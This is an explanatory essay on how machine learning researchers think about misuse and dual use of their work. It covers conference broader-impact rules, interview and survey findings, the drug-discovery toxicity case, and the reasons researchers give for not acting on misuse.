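# How machine learning researchers reason about misuse of their work

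## What counts as misuse, and what conferences have asked authors to say about it

Machine learning researchers publish most of their work openly. A paper describes a method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and the authors often put the code, data and trained model online too. Shevlane observes in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that this sharing is routine and expected in AI research. People with harmful aims can read and download the same material. For example, research on synthetic images and video gave rise to deepfakes (realistic fabricated footage of real people), which have helped to spread disinformation. In 2020 one of the field's largest conferences began to require all submitting authors to write about their work's effects on society, and organisers have rewritten such rules several times since.

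### Misuse, dual use and unintended consequences

Misuse is the deliberate use of a research result by someone else to cause harm. Work is dual use if someone could put it to harmful use, even though its makers intended no harm. A program that imitates voices is dual use as soon as it is finished, but it isn't misused until someone clones a voice with it to commit fraud.

"Dual use" has an older and narrower meaning in export law, where the European Union applies it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) say in *Thorny Roses* that this meaning fits only some of the work in natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text. They surveyed people in the field about a broader draft definition, which covered any task that someone could intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. Of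 the 48 who completed the survey, 56% agreed with it, but most found it too vague and wanted to know what counted as a "task" and as "harmful". The final version defines dual use as "the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts" (such as code, data and models) that their makers developed without harmful intent. Strictly speaking, this describes the act of misuse, and the clause about the makers' intent marks the work as dual-use.

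The definition leaves out harms that nobody intends, such as a translation system that treats men and women differently because of its training data. It also leaves out work whose main use is harmful, such as, in Kaffee and colleagues' example, predicting which offenders will reoffend. That second exclusion is open to dispute, because people who build such predictors would presumably describe the main use as helping courts. Whether the work is excluded therefore depends largely on who decides what its main use is. The definition also covers "violence" but not "sanction", meaning penalties that those in power regard as justified. This makes a lawful government surveillance programme hard to classify, although respondents often named surveillance by governments as a harm.

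An unintended consequence is an effect the researcher did not aim for, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 of *unanticipated* consequences, and Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, explain how the two words differ. If nobody anticipated an effect, nobody can have intended it, but a researcher may foresee an effect, not want it, and go ahead anyway. Most writers now use "unintended" for both cases, which obscures the difference.

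The word "unintended" describes only the author's aims, but readers easily take it to mean that nobody could have known. Parvin and Pollock, whom Do and colleagues quote, argue that the word lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". Once an effect is called unintended, it looks too messy or too far out of scope for anyone to have dealt with beforehand. This is especially a problem with misuse, which is always unintended by the author because someone else commits it. Intent is therefore a poor test, and it is better to ask whether the author could have foreseen the use and could have made it harder. Researchers who improve an image generator do not aim to produce deepfakes, but the connection is plain enough that NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, uses it as an example of an effect worth mentioning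 in a paper. Do and colleagues accordingly count consequences as unintended when researchers could have foreseen them but did not address them.

### How a paper moves through a conference

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at yearly conferences rather than in journals. The three best known are NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

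Researchers have the most freedom before there is a paper. They can choose a problem without obvious harmful uses, or work on a defence instead of an attack. Conferences have no say in that choice. A university ethics board may have one if the research involves human subjects, but such boards look at the effects on those subjects and much less at later applications, as Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) explain in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. During the experiments, researchers can keep dangerous material out of the training data or test how easily someone could abuse the model. Acting early takes less effort, but the harms are often easier to identify once the code or model exists, as Kaffee and colleagues point out, and by then the researchers have already done most of the work.

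Authors decide how much detail to give and whether to discuss misuse while they are writing. Many also post a preprint, a public version that has not been reviewed, which all three conferences allow before or during review. If a paper has a preprint, its method is already public by the time a conference raises any ethical objection.

Next the authors submit an anonymous version, often with code attached. A few other researchers review it, an area chair weighs their reports, and the program chairs make the final decision. A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can put an ethics flag on the paper. Specialist ethics reviewers then comment, and the authors can reply. NeurIPS and ICML let authors answer the reviews but not upload a revised paper at this stage, while ICLR allows revisions. Authors usually add public links to code after acceptance, when they prepare the final version.

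ICML now publishes the original submission and its supplementary files alongside the final version of every accepted paper. ICLR makes all submissions public, including rejected ones, and keeps a paper public even if the authors withdraw it after the deadline. An author who notices a route to misuse during review and cuts the relevant passage will therefore leave the original text public. NeurIPS (2026), by contrast, keeps rejected papers private unless the authors choose otherwise.

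The authors' last decision is whether to release the code and the model in full, in part, to selected people or not at all. The conferences tend to encourage release. ICML counts easy availability of code in a paper's favour. NeurIPS does not require code, but it asks for some reasonable way for others to reproduce the results.

### From a 2018 proposal to the 2021 checklist

The rules go back to a proposal that the Future of Computing Academy, a group of young computer scientists, published on its blog on 29 March 2018. The academy's chair, Brent Hecht, wrote it with eleven colleagues. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, 2018) argued that computing researchers could no longer assume their work did more good than harm, and that a small change to peer review would force them to look harder at the harm. Authors would have to disclose possible negative consequences or risk rejection, as Gibney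 (2018) reported after interviewing Hecht. He told her that without some such measure, the field might join oil and tobacco as industries whose researchers history judges unfavourably.

The proposal relied on career incentives. Researchers need publications, and Hecht told Quartz that having to present work with visible negative impacts "over and over again" would affect people's decisions. He hoped to change which problems researchers chose, even though the pressure came at the end of a project. He also wanted a similar section in research funding applications, which come much earlier.

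NeurIPS adopted a milder version in 2020. Authors had to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". The stated purpose was to make them think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products. Reviewers had to check that the section was adequate. Hecht's version had put acceptance at stake, but the NeurIPS organisers would not reject a paper solely because of this section. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

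Prunkl and colleagues compared the new requirement with older ones. It was broader than ethics board review because it covered future applications and research without human subjects. Unlike with most funders' forms, authors had to address negative effects as well as benefits. Its weakness was that it came after the research was finished, whereas funders and ethics boards step in before a project begins. An author who discovers a serious misuse when submitting to NeurIPS can still reword the paper or hold back the code, but can no longer change how the research was done.

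The separate section lasted one year as a requirement. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, the 2021 program chairs, explained the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021). They had concluded from author feedback, a workshop and conversations with researchers that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. They replaced the section with a checklist at the end of the paper, where authors answered yes, no or not applicable to questions about reproducibility, limitations and possible negative effects on society. They included it in the paper template so that authors would see it while still writing. A "no" was acceptable in some cases, and reviewers were to reward candour about negative effects.

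The 2020 section had not counted towards the page limit, but the new discussion did, wherever it appeared in the paper. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impact first. They did not require this, so authors could use the space for something else, such as another experiment.

Other organisers adopted this approach. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language-processing conferences, included a question about potential risks in its checklist, with examples such as disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. ICML based its 2024 paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. NeurIPS added a Code of Ethics in 2023, and its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) quotes Hecht's warning about assuming a net benefit.

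### The rules in 2026

The three conferences have ended up with different obligations.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must supply | Completed checklist | Impact statement in its own section | Acknowledgement of the Code of Ethics |
| Discussion of effects on society | Anywhere in the paper, within the page limit | In the impact statement, outside the page limit | Optional ethics statement of up to one page, outside the limit |
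| Rejection on ethical grounds | By program chairs, in extreme cases | By program chairs, in extreme cases | The conference reserves the right |

NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Three of the checklist's sixteen questions bear on misuse. They cover whether the research conforms to the Code of Ethics (question 9), whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society (question 10), and safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators (question 11). Authors justify each answer in a sentence or two, and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. In April 2026, however, the conference's online guidance still had a narrower version of question 10, which covered only negative impacts and applied only where appropriate to the paper's scope.

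Under the guidance on question 10, authors should mention "a direct path to any negative applications". A better generative model has such a path to deepfakes, but in the organisers' view a generic algorithm for training neural networks does not, even though it would let people train deepfake generators faster. ICML's *Research Ethics* similarly says that authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly tied to their methods, but need not deal comprehensively with general-purpose methods "applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways".

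This spares authors a lot of guesswork, since almost any advance in machine learning could help somebody do something bad. But it also means that the more general a method is, the less its authors have to write about misuse, no matter how much the method would help a malicious user. "Speculative", like "unintended", can also cover a use that an author could easily have foreseen. At NeurIPS, Question 11 partly makes up for the leniency toward general methods, because it applies to a general-purpose model once the authors release it.

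The NeurIPS Code of Ethics goes further than the checklist. Contributors should consider foreseeable ways in which people could use or misuse their technology to harm, injure or kill. The conference does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should release high-risk models with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. If they expose a security flaw, they should follow the system owner's procedures for responsible disclosure. They should also make code, weights (a model's trained parameters) and other settings accessible for outside scrutiny. The Code of Ethics has no rule for cases where safeguards and scrutiny conflict, but the checklist guidance allows authors to limit access to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results.

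ICML requires a statement in every paper except position papers. Where the implications are well established, authors may copy a stock text saying that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers caution that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. Reviewers choose from six categories of flag. None is called misuse, but the closest is "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", which ICML illustrates with weapons and human rights.

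ICLR's Code of Ethics, which its organisers last reviewed in August 2020, seems to impose the strongest duty of the three. It obliges "those responsible" to undo or mitigate unintended harm as much as possible. The code does not specify whether an author is responsible for what a stranger does with a published method, and authors do not have to show how they have met the duty. They acknowledge the code when they submit, and those who see no ethical issue in their paper can leave out the ethics statement. For its 2027 conference, with papers due in September 2026, ICLR introduced a compulsory statement on authors' use of AI but kept the ethics statement optional.

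## When researchers think about misuse of their work

Authors encounter conference rules when most of the research is finished. Until then, whether anyone considers misuse depends mainly on the researchers and the people around them. The evidence is thin, consisting of one set of interviews, a small survey, and a company's account of how its staff first came to consider misuse. The interviews and the company's account suggest that researchers tend to think about misuse when someone or something else prompts them to.

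### Twenty interviews

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from ten research universities in North America. Nine worked mainly in AI or closely related areas such as language processing and computer vision, and the rest worked in fields such as security, robotics and accessibility. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors. The interviewers chose people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. About half had already released such a system, so they had more reason than most academics to think about how strangers would use their work.

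Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. To keep participants from feeling accused, the interviewers told them that unintended consequences were a fairly new topic in computer science, and asked about the habits of their labs and fields as well as their own. All 20 said it was important to consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 recalled unintended consequences of their own work that emerged after they had tested or released it.

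A few participants heard about possible harms early, and one gave up an idea at the start of a doctorate. But none had a regular point in a project at which they looked for harms, or a method for finding them. Some also doubted that anyone would want to misuse their work, or that dealing with misuse was their job.

Do and colleagues acknowledge that people may sound more concerned in interviews than they are. This makes the interviewees' unanimous agreement that the issue is important weaker evidence of concern. Their admission that they did little about it is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter them.

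The interviews also covered much more than misuse. One participant had built an application for sharing content and learned from user tests that some of the content was unsuitable for part of the audience. This was an unintended consequence rather than misuse, because nobody had set out to do harm. The interviews therefore show how researchers come to think about harm in general, but misuse can't be counted separately.

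### What prompts the thought

Some participants first heard about a possible harm in casual conversation. A colleague would raise a doubt in a lab meeting or after a presentation, and the group might discuss it. At least nine of the 20 described something like this. One doctoral student called such conversations "accidental" and didn't think they were a good substitute for going through every part of a tool. Another welcomed such comments but found that presenting a project did not by itself prompt them.

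Junior researchers also relied on their advisors. One student's advisor turned down an idea because it could have "some negative use cases". A veto at that point wastes little work, since nobody has run an experiment or started writing the paper. But it only works if the advisor spots the problem, and a new faculty member told the interviewers that he felt "incredibly ill-equipped" to do anything useful about negative consequences. Some of the more senior participants believed that students were well prepared because most of them now take ethics courses, so students and advisors may each be counting on the other to notice problems. The courses did help in one lab, where a student who had taken one pointed out ethical problems that an assistant professor had overlooked.

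Participants anticipated consequences most dependably when a funder, a university ethics board or a conference required them to fill in a form. A grant application comes early enough to affect the research, but one participant noted that applicants usually present their impact in a positive light because they want the money. A conference statement comes late, and another participant said it gets researchers to think about consequences "when they are writing" and not "when they are designing studies".

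Public incidents prompted researchers most forcefully to think about misuse. One doctoral student learned of a problem with her project from Reddit comments on a video of it, and eventually changed her research topic. Another put a demo of a language system online, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. She spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter, and finally issued a public disclaimer.

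Thirteen participants described how an experience of unintended consequences had affected their later research decisions. Five consulted experts, three adjusted the project they were working on, three found a new research direction, and three dropped a project or an idea. (One person did two of these things.) Ten participants also repaired the system. So experience changes what researchers do, but usually after the consequences have begun. This is a serious weakness for misuse, because researchers can fix or take down a faulty demonstration, but they can't take back a published method or a set of model weights that someone has already copied.

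Researchers also rarely learn from each other's experience. Two participants discovered harmful consequences after publication and wanted to add a note to their papers, but they would have had to retract the paper or extend it with substantial new work. Neither managed to share what they had learned. Another participant looked through similar papers for problems their authors had run into and found that they often hadn't recorded any.

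Card sets and other tools for brainstorming about the effects of technology already existed, but none of the 20 reported using them. Do and colleagues recommended collecting cases in which computing research had done harm, partly to counter the feeling that such things happen only to other people. *BLIP* (2024) takes a similar approach with a system that automatically collects, summarises and sorts examples of technology's undesirable consequences, though researchers still have to decide to look at them.

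### A survey that asked about misuse directly

Kaffee and colleagues asked language researchers about the misuse of their work in the same survey that produced their definition of dual use. The survey ran from April to June 2022 and was advertised on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed it. Most of these worked in academia, with doctoral students as the largest group, and all but a few were in Europe or North America.

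Of the 48 respondents, 77% (about 37) called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% (about 22) thought about it often or always. At least 15 therefore considered it important without thinking about it often. Agreement in principle was also common in the wider field. Kaffee and colleagues cite another 2022 survey of language researchers, by Michael and colleagues, in which 59% agreed that it is unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse.

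Respondents easily thought of harms once the survey asked. For each task they worked on, they listed harmful uses and rated the task's vulnerability to misuse from 1 to 5. They often named disinformation and other manipulation, along with surveillance and the oppression of marginalised groups. Applications of language processing scored 4.3 on average, text generation 3.8, and the retrieval and mining of text 2.7. Some of these averages may rest on as few as three answers, so the ranking means little. It is more informative that respondents named harms so easily, because this suggests that many researchers can foresee misuse but don't often stop to do so.

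The survey also asked when in a project respondents considered misuse. They most often chose the stages of developing ideas or writing the paper, and less often those after submission or publication. The interviews were less encouraging, as nobody in them routinely looked for harms. The survey and interviews used different samples, but they also used different methods, and it is easier to tick a box for the idea stage than to tell an interviewer what one did at that stage.

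The answers on stages are also hard to interpret. More than half of the respondents (58.3%) ticked "At none of these stages". Kaffee and colleagues conclude that the list was not specific enough, and point out that these respondents also selected the closest stages. However, someone who rarely thinks about misuse could also have ticked "none".

Asked what they did to limit misuse, 31.8% of respondents said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. (The base was probably a little under 48, because 31.8% of 48 is not a whole number.) Another 22.7% chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse. One wrote of preferring "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised", but respondents did not explain how they recognised such tasks. Others limited access to their data or models, or wrote about risks and limitations in the paper. A written warning may inform readers, but it doesn't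 make misuse harder, so not everyone outside the 31.8% took a concrete step.

Only 37.5% of respondents were positive about their institution's support for preventing misuse. Although 61% had used some form of institutional support, 14% had none available. Most had access to an ethics board, but research on a language model may involve no human subjects for the board to protect, so a researcher worried about fraud or propaganda could still have nobody to ask.

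With only 48 respondents, the survey can't give reliable percentages for the field. Kaffee and colleagues expect that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish it. If so, the results probably overstate how often language researchers think about misuse. But a few of those who finished were hostile to the survey's premises, including one who wrote "Please don't ruin science." Most of those who dropped out did so after the opening questions about their background. The form then asked them to list their research tasks and the harmful uses of each, so some may have quit because this was tedious, not because they were indifferent to misuse.

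### The drug researchers who had never considered it

Researchers who have never thought about misuse are hard to identify with a survey, because the first question prompts them to think about it. A case from drug discovery provides a rare account of researchers' thinking just before and after they first considered misuse.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses machine learning to search for treatments for rare diseases. As part of this work, it predicts which molecules would be toxic so that it can rule them out. A conference in Switzerland where scientists look for security threats in new chemistry and biology invited the company to explain how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, told Chemistry World that he and his colleagues didn't know what to say at first. Within five minutes of discussing it, they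 saw how their own software could help someone look for poisons. They tested the idea on a computer, without making any of the substances, and the results included known chemical weapons.

Urbina and his co-authors published a commentary about the experience in 2022. It warned others in their field to be more alert to the risk, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reported. They wrote that they had never thought about misuse before the invitation, and they called themselves naive. They had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they associated security concerns with laboratories that handle dangerous germs and chemicals, while they worked mostly on computers. They had not considered misuse even during their own projects on Ebola and on substances that damage the nervous system.

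Unlike the 15 or more survey respondents who thought misuse important but seldom considered it, the drug researchers had never asked how their work might be misused. Once they did, they found an answer within minutes. A compulsory question early in the project might have prompted them to ask just as effectively as an international conference did. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, described such an arrangement to Chemistry World. He advises a British programme for new AI companies that asks every firm in its first weeks how someone might misuse its technology and what the firm would do about it.

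After finding the problem, the team had to decide how much to publish. They described the finding and warned their colleagues, but left details of the method out of the article and showed them only to its reviewers. They acknowledged that deleting the molecules from their computers would not remove the knowledge of how to produce them again. Their software was a commercial product, so they already controlled who could use it. They said they would restrict any future models they offered to the public or provide them only through a controlled online service. They recommended that other researchers use the same kind of service and make code and data available on request.

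They also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina planned to discuss misuse in all his later papers. He told Chemistry World that he was still "a big proponent" of sharing data, but he complained that new guidelines on sharing from the US National Institutes of Health did not contain a single sentence about how people could misuse what researchers shared.

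Other experts disagreed about how much the episode mattered. Avin was less surprised by the result than by the shock it caused among drug researchers, since testing a system for harmful uses should have been natural. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, doubted that AI changed much, because existing chemical weapons are already very toxic and skilled chemists have long been able to design new molecules. He also warned that consequences are hard to predict, citing CFCs, refrigerants that seemed a great advance until scientists learned that they harmed the environment. That example fits unintended consequences better than misuse, because Urbina's team needed only a five-minute conversation to see how their system could be misused, and no such conversation could have revealed the effect of CFCs.

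One company's account of itself can't show how common such blind spots are. Training doesn't seem to remove them, at least in the life sciences, where the US government has an official definition of dual-use research of concern. In the *Unmet Expectations* survey of life scientists, 70% of participants had been trained on laboratory accidents but only 13% on deliberate misuse.

### Surveys and interviews since ChatGPT

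Kaffee and colleagues closed their survey five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Do and colleagues presented their interviews in April 2023. Text generators have since become everyday products, and researchers may well think about misuse more than they used to. Newer studies find plenty of concern but provide much less evidence about habits, because their questions cover AI in general or a whole subfield. Researchers therefore still seem to regard misuse as a real problem. It is uncertain whether they now consider it more often in their own projects.

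The executive board of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for language processing, asked each of its special interest groups for an overview of dual-use issues. The group on language generation surveyed its 400 to 500 members in October 2024 and received 23 replies, about 5%. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, reports that respondents named large-scale disinformation, impersonation, and scams with personalised messages. They also listed job losses, energy use and the decline of minority languages, because he used "dual use" in a broad sense that includes any unintended harm.

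Two of the 23 rejected the question. One thought misuse wasn't specific to language generation, since people can use any technology maliciously. The other called the question "ridiculous" and compared it to asking about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg agreed that people can misuse anything, but replied that academics hold a privileged position and should think about how their work influences society. The comparison also ignores differences in degree, since a language generation system can write thousands of fraudulent letters, each adapted to its recipient.

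Members suggested remedies such as workshops, detectors for generated text, and a requirement that authors think about dual use. One proposal was to release as much as possible openly so that others could examine it. Some respondents to Kaffee and colleagues had instead limited access to their work to prevent misuse. Researchers who agree that misuse matters can thus disagree about how openly to release their code.

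A far larger survey went to almost 100,000 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries, most of them at universities or research organisations. They asked each respondent what one thing worried them most about AI and sorted the answers into categories. Deliberate harmful use was the most common, but made up only 10.6% of answers. Next, at 9.9%, was a category they labelled "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use. The two categories are hard to separate, since their example of "misuse" is a worry about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands".

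The percentages are low partly because the question asked for a single worry. Tech Brew (2025) reported that when the same survey offered a list of possible negative effects, 77% selected misinformation and fake news and 59% selected increases in cybercrime. The response rate was under 8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. The survey is still much stronger evidence of concern than 48 responses from one branch of AI.

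Two thirds of the respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems" should bear responsibility for the effects of those systems. An academic who publishes a training method could agree with this and still take no steps against misuse, if they regard the company that later builds a product with the method as the creator. O'Donovan and colleagues found some evidence that researchers see a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for how people use it. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

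*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on the most recent interviews, held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, decisions about the most capable systems will depend less on what individual authors consider while writing a paper and more on the companies that employ them.

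## The reasons researchers give for not acting on misuse

Researchers who think of a possible misuse often have a reason for not acting on it. Do and colleagues heard several such reasons from people who had just agreed that harmful consequences were important, and concluded that many participants were unintentionally deflecting responsibility. Engineers in companies and open-source projects have given interviewers similar reasons.

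Most of these reasons are sound in some circumstances, but they justify doing nothing only if someone has checked that they hold for the project in question. The philosopher Thomas Douglas examines several of them, with nuclear physics and biology in mind, in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). He asks whether scientists may ever decide what to research or publish without considering how people are likely to use it, and concludes that there is very little room for this.

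### Good aims

A professor of language processing told Do and colleagues that she designs her research to reduce an existing problem, so "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". A doctoral student said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful". An associate professor who works on security contrasted his research, which he aimed at "societal good", with technologies that had caused more problems.

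Aims do affect risk, because someone who sets out to reduce a harm will probably choose different problems from someone who doesn't care, and will know more about that harm. Intent also affects how much we blame people. Douglas accepts that arms manufacturers may have a somewhat weaker duty to look into misuse if they neither intend it nor are directly responsible for it. He compares scientific knowledge to other tools that people can misuse, so the same presumably applies to scientists.

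He thinks researchers still have a duty to consider misuse. Most people expect arms manufacturers to consider who is buying their weapons, and expect the same of a company whose household cleaning chemicals can be used to make illegal drugs. Misuse depends on the aims of the person who commits it, which can't be inferred from the researcher's aims. The software at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could help a poisoner because it recognised toxic molecules, the same ability that made it useful for protecting patients.

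Funders may also have their own aims. One doctoral student said his computer vision project had made it "easier for the NSA", the US National Security Agency, to spy on people. He hadn't anticipated this, and he reconciled himself to it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". If the funder wanted this result, it is doubtful whether it counts as misuse, but the student's intentions clearly had little to do with it.

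Good aims can therefore be a reason to continue with a project, but only after someone has considered how others might use it.

### Work that is too general or too early

Some researchers say that their work has no particular use yet. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI, most of them in companies or open-source projects and four at universities. One academic had developed a general procedure for optimising machine learning models. When asked whether any use of it would worry him, he replied "nothing that would concern me", apart from the general ways people can abuse machine learning. An interviewee compared his work to making equipment that produces pipe, which a customer turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

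Others say it is too soon to tell. Nearly all the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed described their research as a step towards "future work", and felt that any misuse would do too little harm to need attention at this stage. Some authors say similar things in print. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) quotes an impact statement in which the authors call the ethical effects of applying their work to real data an "indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect".

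The difficulty of predicting misuse is a serious argument against trying to assess it. Douglas points out that scientists don't know in advance what a project will discover, or who will use the discovery and for what. A careful assessment of likely uses takes time and expertise, and it may not be worth the effort if the result is mostly guesswork. This is especially true for an individual scientist who would have to repeat the assessment for every paper.

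A prediction of misuse can be useful without being precise. Misuse is more likely if there is a clear way to make a weapon from a result and some group is known to want such a weapon. Douglas suggests that scientists could limit the effort of predicting misuse by relying on rules of thumb like this one or consulting a specialist agency. He also compares scientists to a government deciding whether to let manufacturers sell arms to rebels in a civil war. The government can't be sure where the weapons will end up, but few people would say that it may therefore ignore the question.

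Researchers have a stronger argument when they say their work is general than when they say it is at an early stage. Widder and Nafus object that the academic's procedure would also improve harmful systems, so he contributes to whatever harm they do. It would, but it would improve beneficial systems too, and there may be no way to help one kind without the other. If he can't identify any particular misuse, it is hard to say what he should do differently. Similarly, the NeurIPS guidance doesn't require papers on generic training algorithms to mention deepfakes. The argument is much weaker for a trained general-purpose model, because anyone who downloads it can use it immediately.

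Early work, on the other hand, moves on to later stages, yet none of the participants in Do and colleagues' study could say at what stage their research would need a closer look. About half of them had already released a system to the public. The doctoral student who used the phrase "future work" had an online demo that drew more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. She also said that it was "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before seeing a system in the real world. That is a fair point, but it is a reason to run a small trial before a public release. Researchers can reasonably put the question off if they also decide when to come back to it. Otherwise, they can keep saying it is too early until the project ends.

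### Someone else's job

"The whole point of the IRB is that we're doing things ethically, right?" one doctoral student asked. IRBs, or institutional review boards, are the ethics boards of US universities and other research organisations. Another student believed his board "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects" of the projects it reviews. A third assumed advisors had already recognised the likely consequences because they had spent long enough in the field. A fourth described colleagues who do the research and "let policymakers or someone else think" about its wider effects.

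An ethics board (IRB) protects the people who take part in a study, so researchers who rely on it to deal with misuse are mistaken about its role. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), it must check that the risks to participants are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. But it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and the rule gives effects on public policy as an example. The Justice Department's version of the rule, in the eCFR, contains the same restriction.

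The board can count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, but can't count what people might later do with that knowledge against it. If researchers asked volunteers to judge whether cloned voices sound real, and used the answers to improve the cloning, the board would check that the volunteers had consented and that their data was safe. It would have no authority to object that the improved system could help fraudsters.

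SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that review boards also try to reduce research-related risks to people who aren't participants. This could help bystanders, but the restriction on long-range effects would remain.

A better argument for leaving misuse to others is that society often divides moral work between people. A lawyer represents one client and relies on the legal system to produce just verdicts. A doctor does the best for each patient and relies on institutions to share out resources fairly. Douglas considers whether scientists could likewise pursue knowledge while specialist bodies deal with misuse. This would avoid duplicated work and let people with security and ethical expertise assess whole types of research at once.

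Researchers seem to need help assessing how their work could affect society. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the possible risks of their projects, including effects on society. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none of these applicants covered future effects on society. In interviews they said that they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did consider larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

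This arrangement works only if the specialist bodies exist and do their share. Douglas doubted in 2014 that they did. The United States had a board that advised on publishing risky microbiology, but most fields had no equivalent, and most funders considered only the desirable uses of research. Machine learning conferences have since added ethics review, but it comes after the work is done and often after a preprint is online. Even a well-staffed agency would depend on researchers to tell it what they had found. Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers are well placed to foresee applications of their own work and its technical risks.

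A researcher can leave misuse to another person or body that will actually look into it and has the information to do so. An advisor who has discussed the project's possible misuses with the student could meet this condition, but an IRB can't, even if its members are conscientious.

### Small contributions and replaceable papers

A doctoral student who worked on language models said the work added little to what malicious users already had. If someone wanted to generate fake news at scale, the student said, "they probably wouldn't even have used our model". *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) quotes a leader of an open-source deepfake project who said others would have done the work anyway. He and the other contributors knew that this kind of software "was going to come about whether or not I participated".

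Most papers are small improvements on earlier ones, so a researcher who says that one paper makes little difference to misuse is often right. But small improvements add up. Suppose a fraud that uses cloned voices costs $1,000 to carry out, and 40 papers each cut the remaining cost by 5%. The first paper lowers the cost to $950, and all 40 together lower it to about $129 ($1,000 × 0.95⁴⁰), a fall of about 87%, even though the last paper saves the fraudster only about $7.

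Each of the 40 authors could truthfully say that their paper made little difference. If one had withheld a paper and nobody had replaced it, the final cost would have been about $135, or about $215 if ten had done so. A single paper can also matter more than its 5% reduction in cost suggests. For a fraudster who can spend only $500, the fourteenth paper makes the scheme affordable, though its authors could not know this.

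These numbers are invented, and real papers vary more. Many wouldn't lower the cost of the fraud at all, a few might halve it, and papers on detecting cloned voices could raise it. But the example shows why "my paper adds little" is a poor justification when everyone in a field can use it. The claim also partly conflicts with what researchers tell reviewers, who want to know how a paper improves on earlier work. Both can be true if the improvement is a slightly better benchmark score that makes no difference to criminals. The claim is less believable if the paper's selling point is that the method is cheaper or easier to use.

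The project leader's claim is harder to answer. If another group publishes the same improvement three months later, the cost of the fraud still falls to $129. An author who holds back keeps it slightly higher for those three months, but gives up the credit and delays any benefits, which may include helping people defend themselves. The deepfake contributors also had good evidence for their view, since the original face-swapping code had circulated publicly before their project began and several competing programs existed.

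One of Douglas's three doubts about this argument is that scientists can sometimes cause a useful delay. In January 2012, researchers agreed to stop work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, after two groups had produced strains that passed through the air between ferrets. They planned to pause for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. A delay of that length might be enough to write new rules or prepare defences. However, the researchers acted together, so the pause is weaker evidence of what one author could achieve alone. Far more people can also reproduce a typical machine learning method than can work with dangerous flu viruses.

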